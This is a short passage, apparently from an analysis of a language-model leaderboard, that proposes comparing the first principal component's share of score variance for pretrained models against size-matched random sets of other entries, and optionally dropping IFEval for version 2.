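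A fair comparison would keep the benchmarks and scoring fixed and change only the models. The leaderboard's tables could be used for this, since they label pretrained models and list every entry's scores on the same six benchmarks. An analyst would compute the first component's share of the variance for the pretrained models, then for random sets of other entries with the same number of models and the same mix of sizes. Otherwise, a higher share among the pretrained models might only reflect a wider range of sizes. For version 2, the analyst should also report the result without IFEval, which favours chat models.
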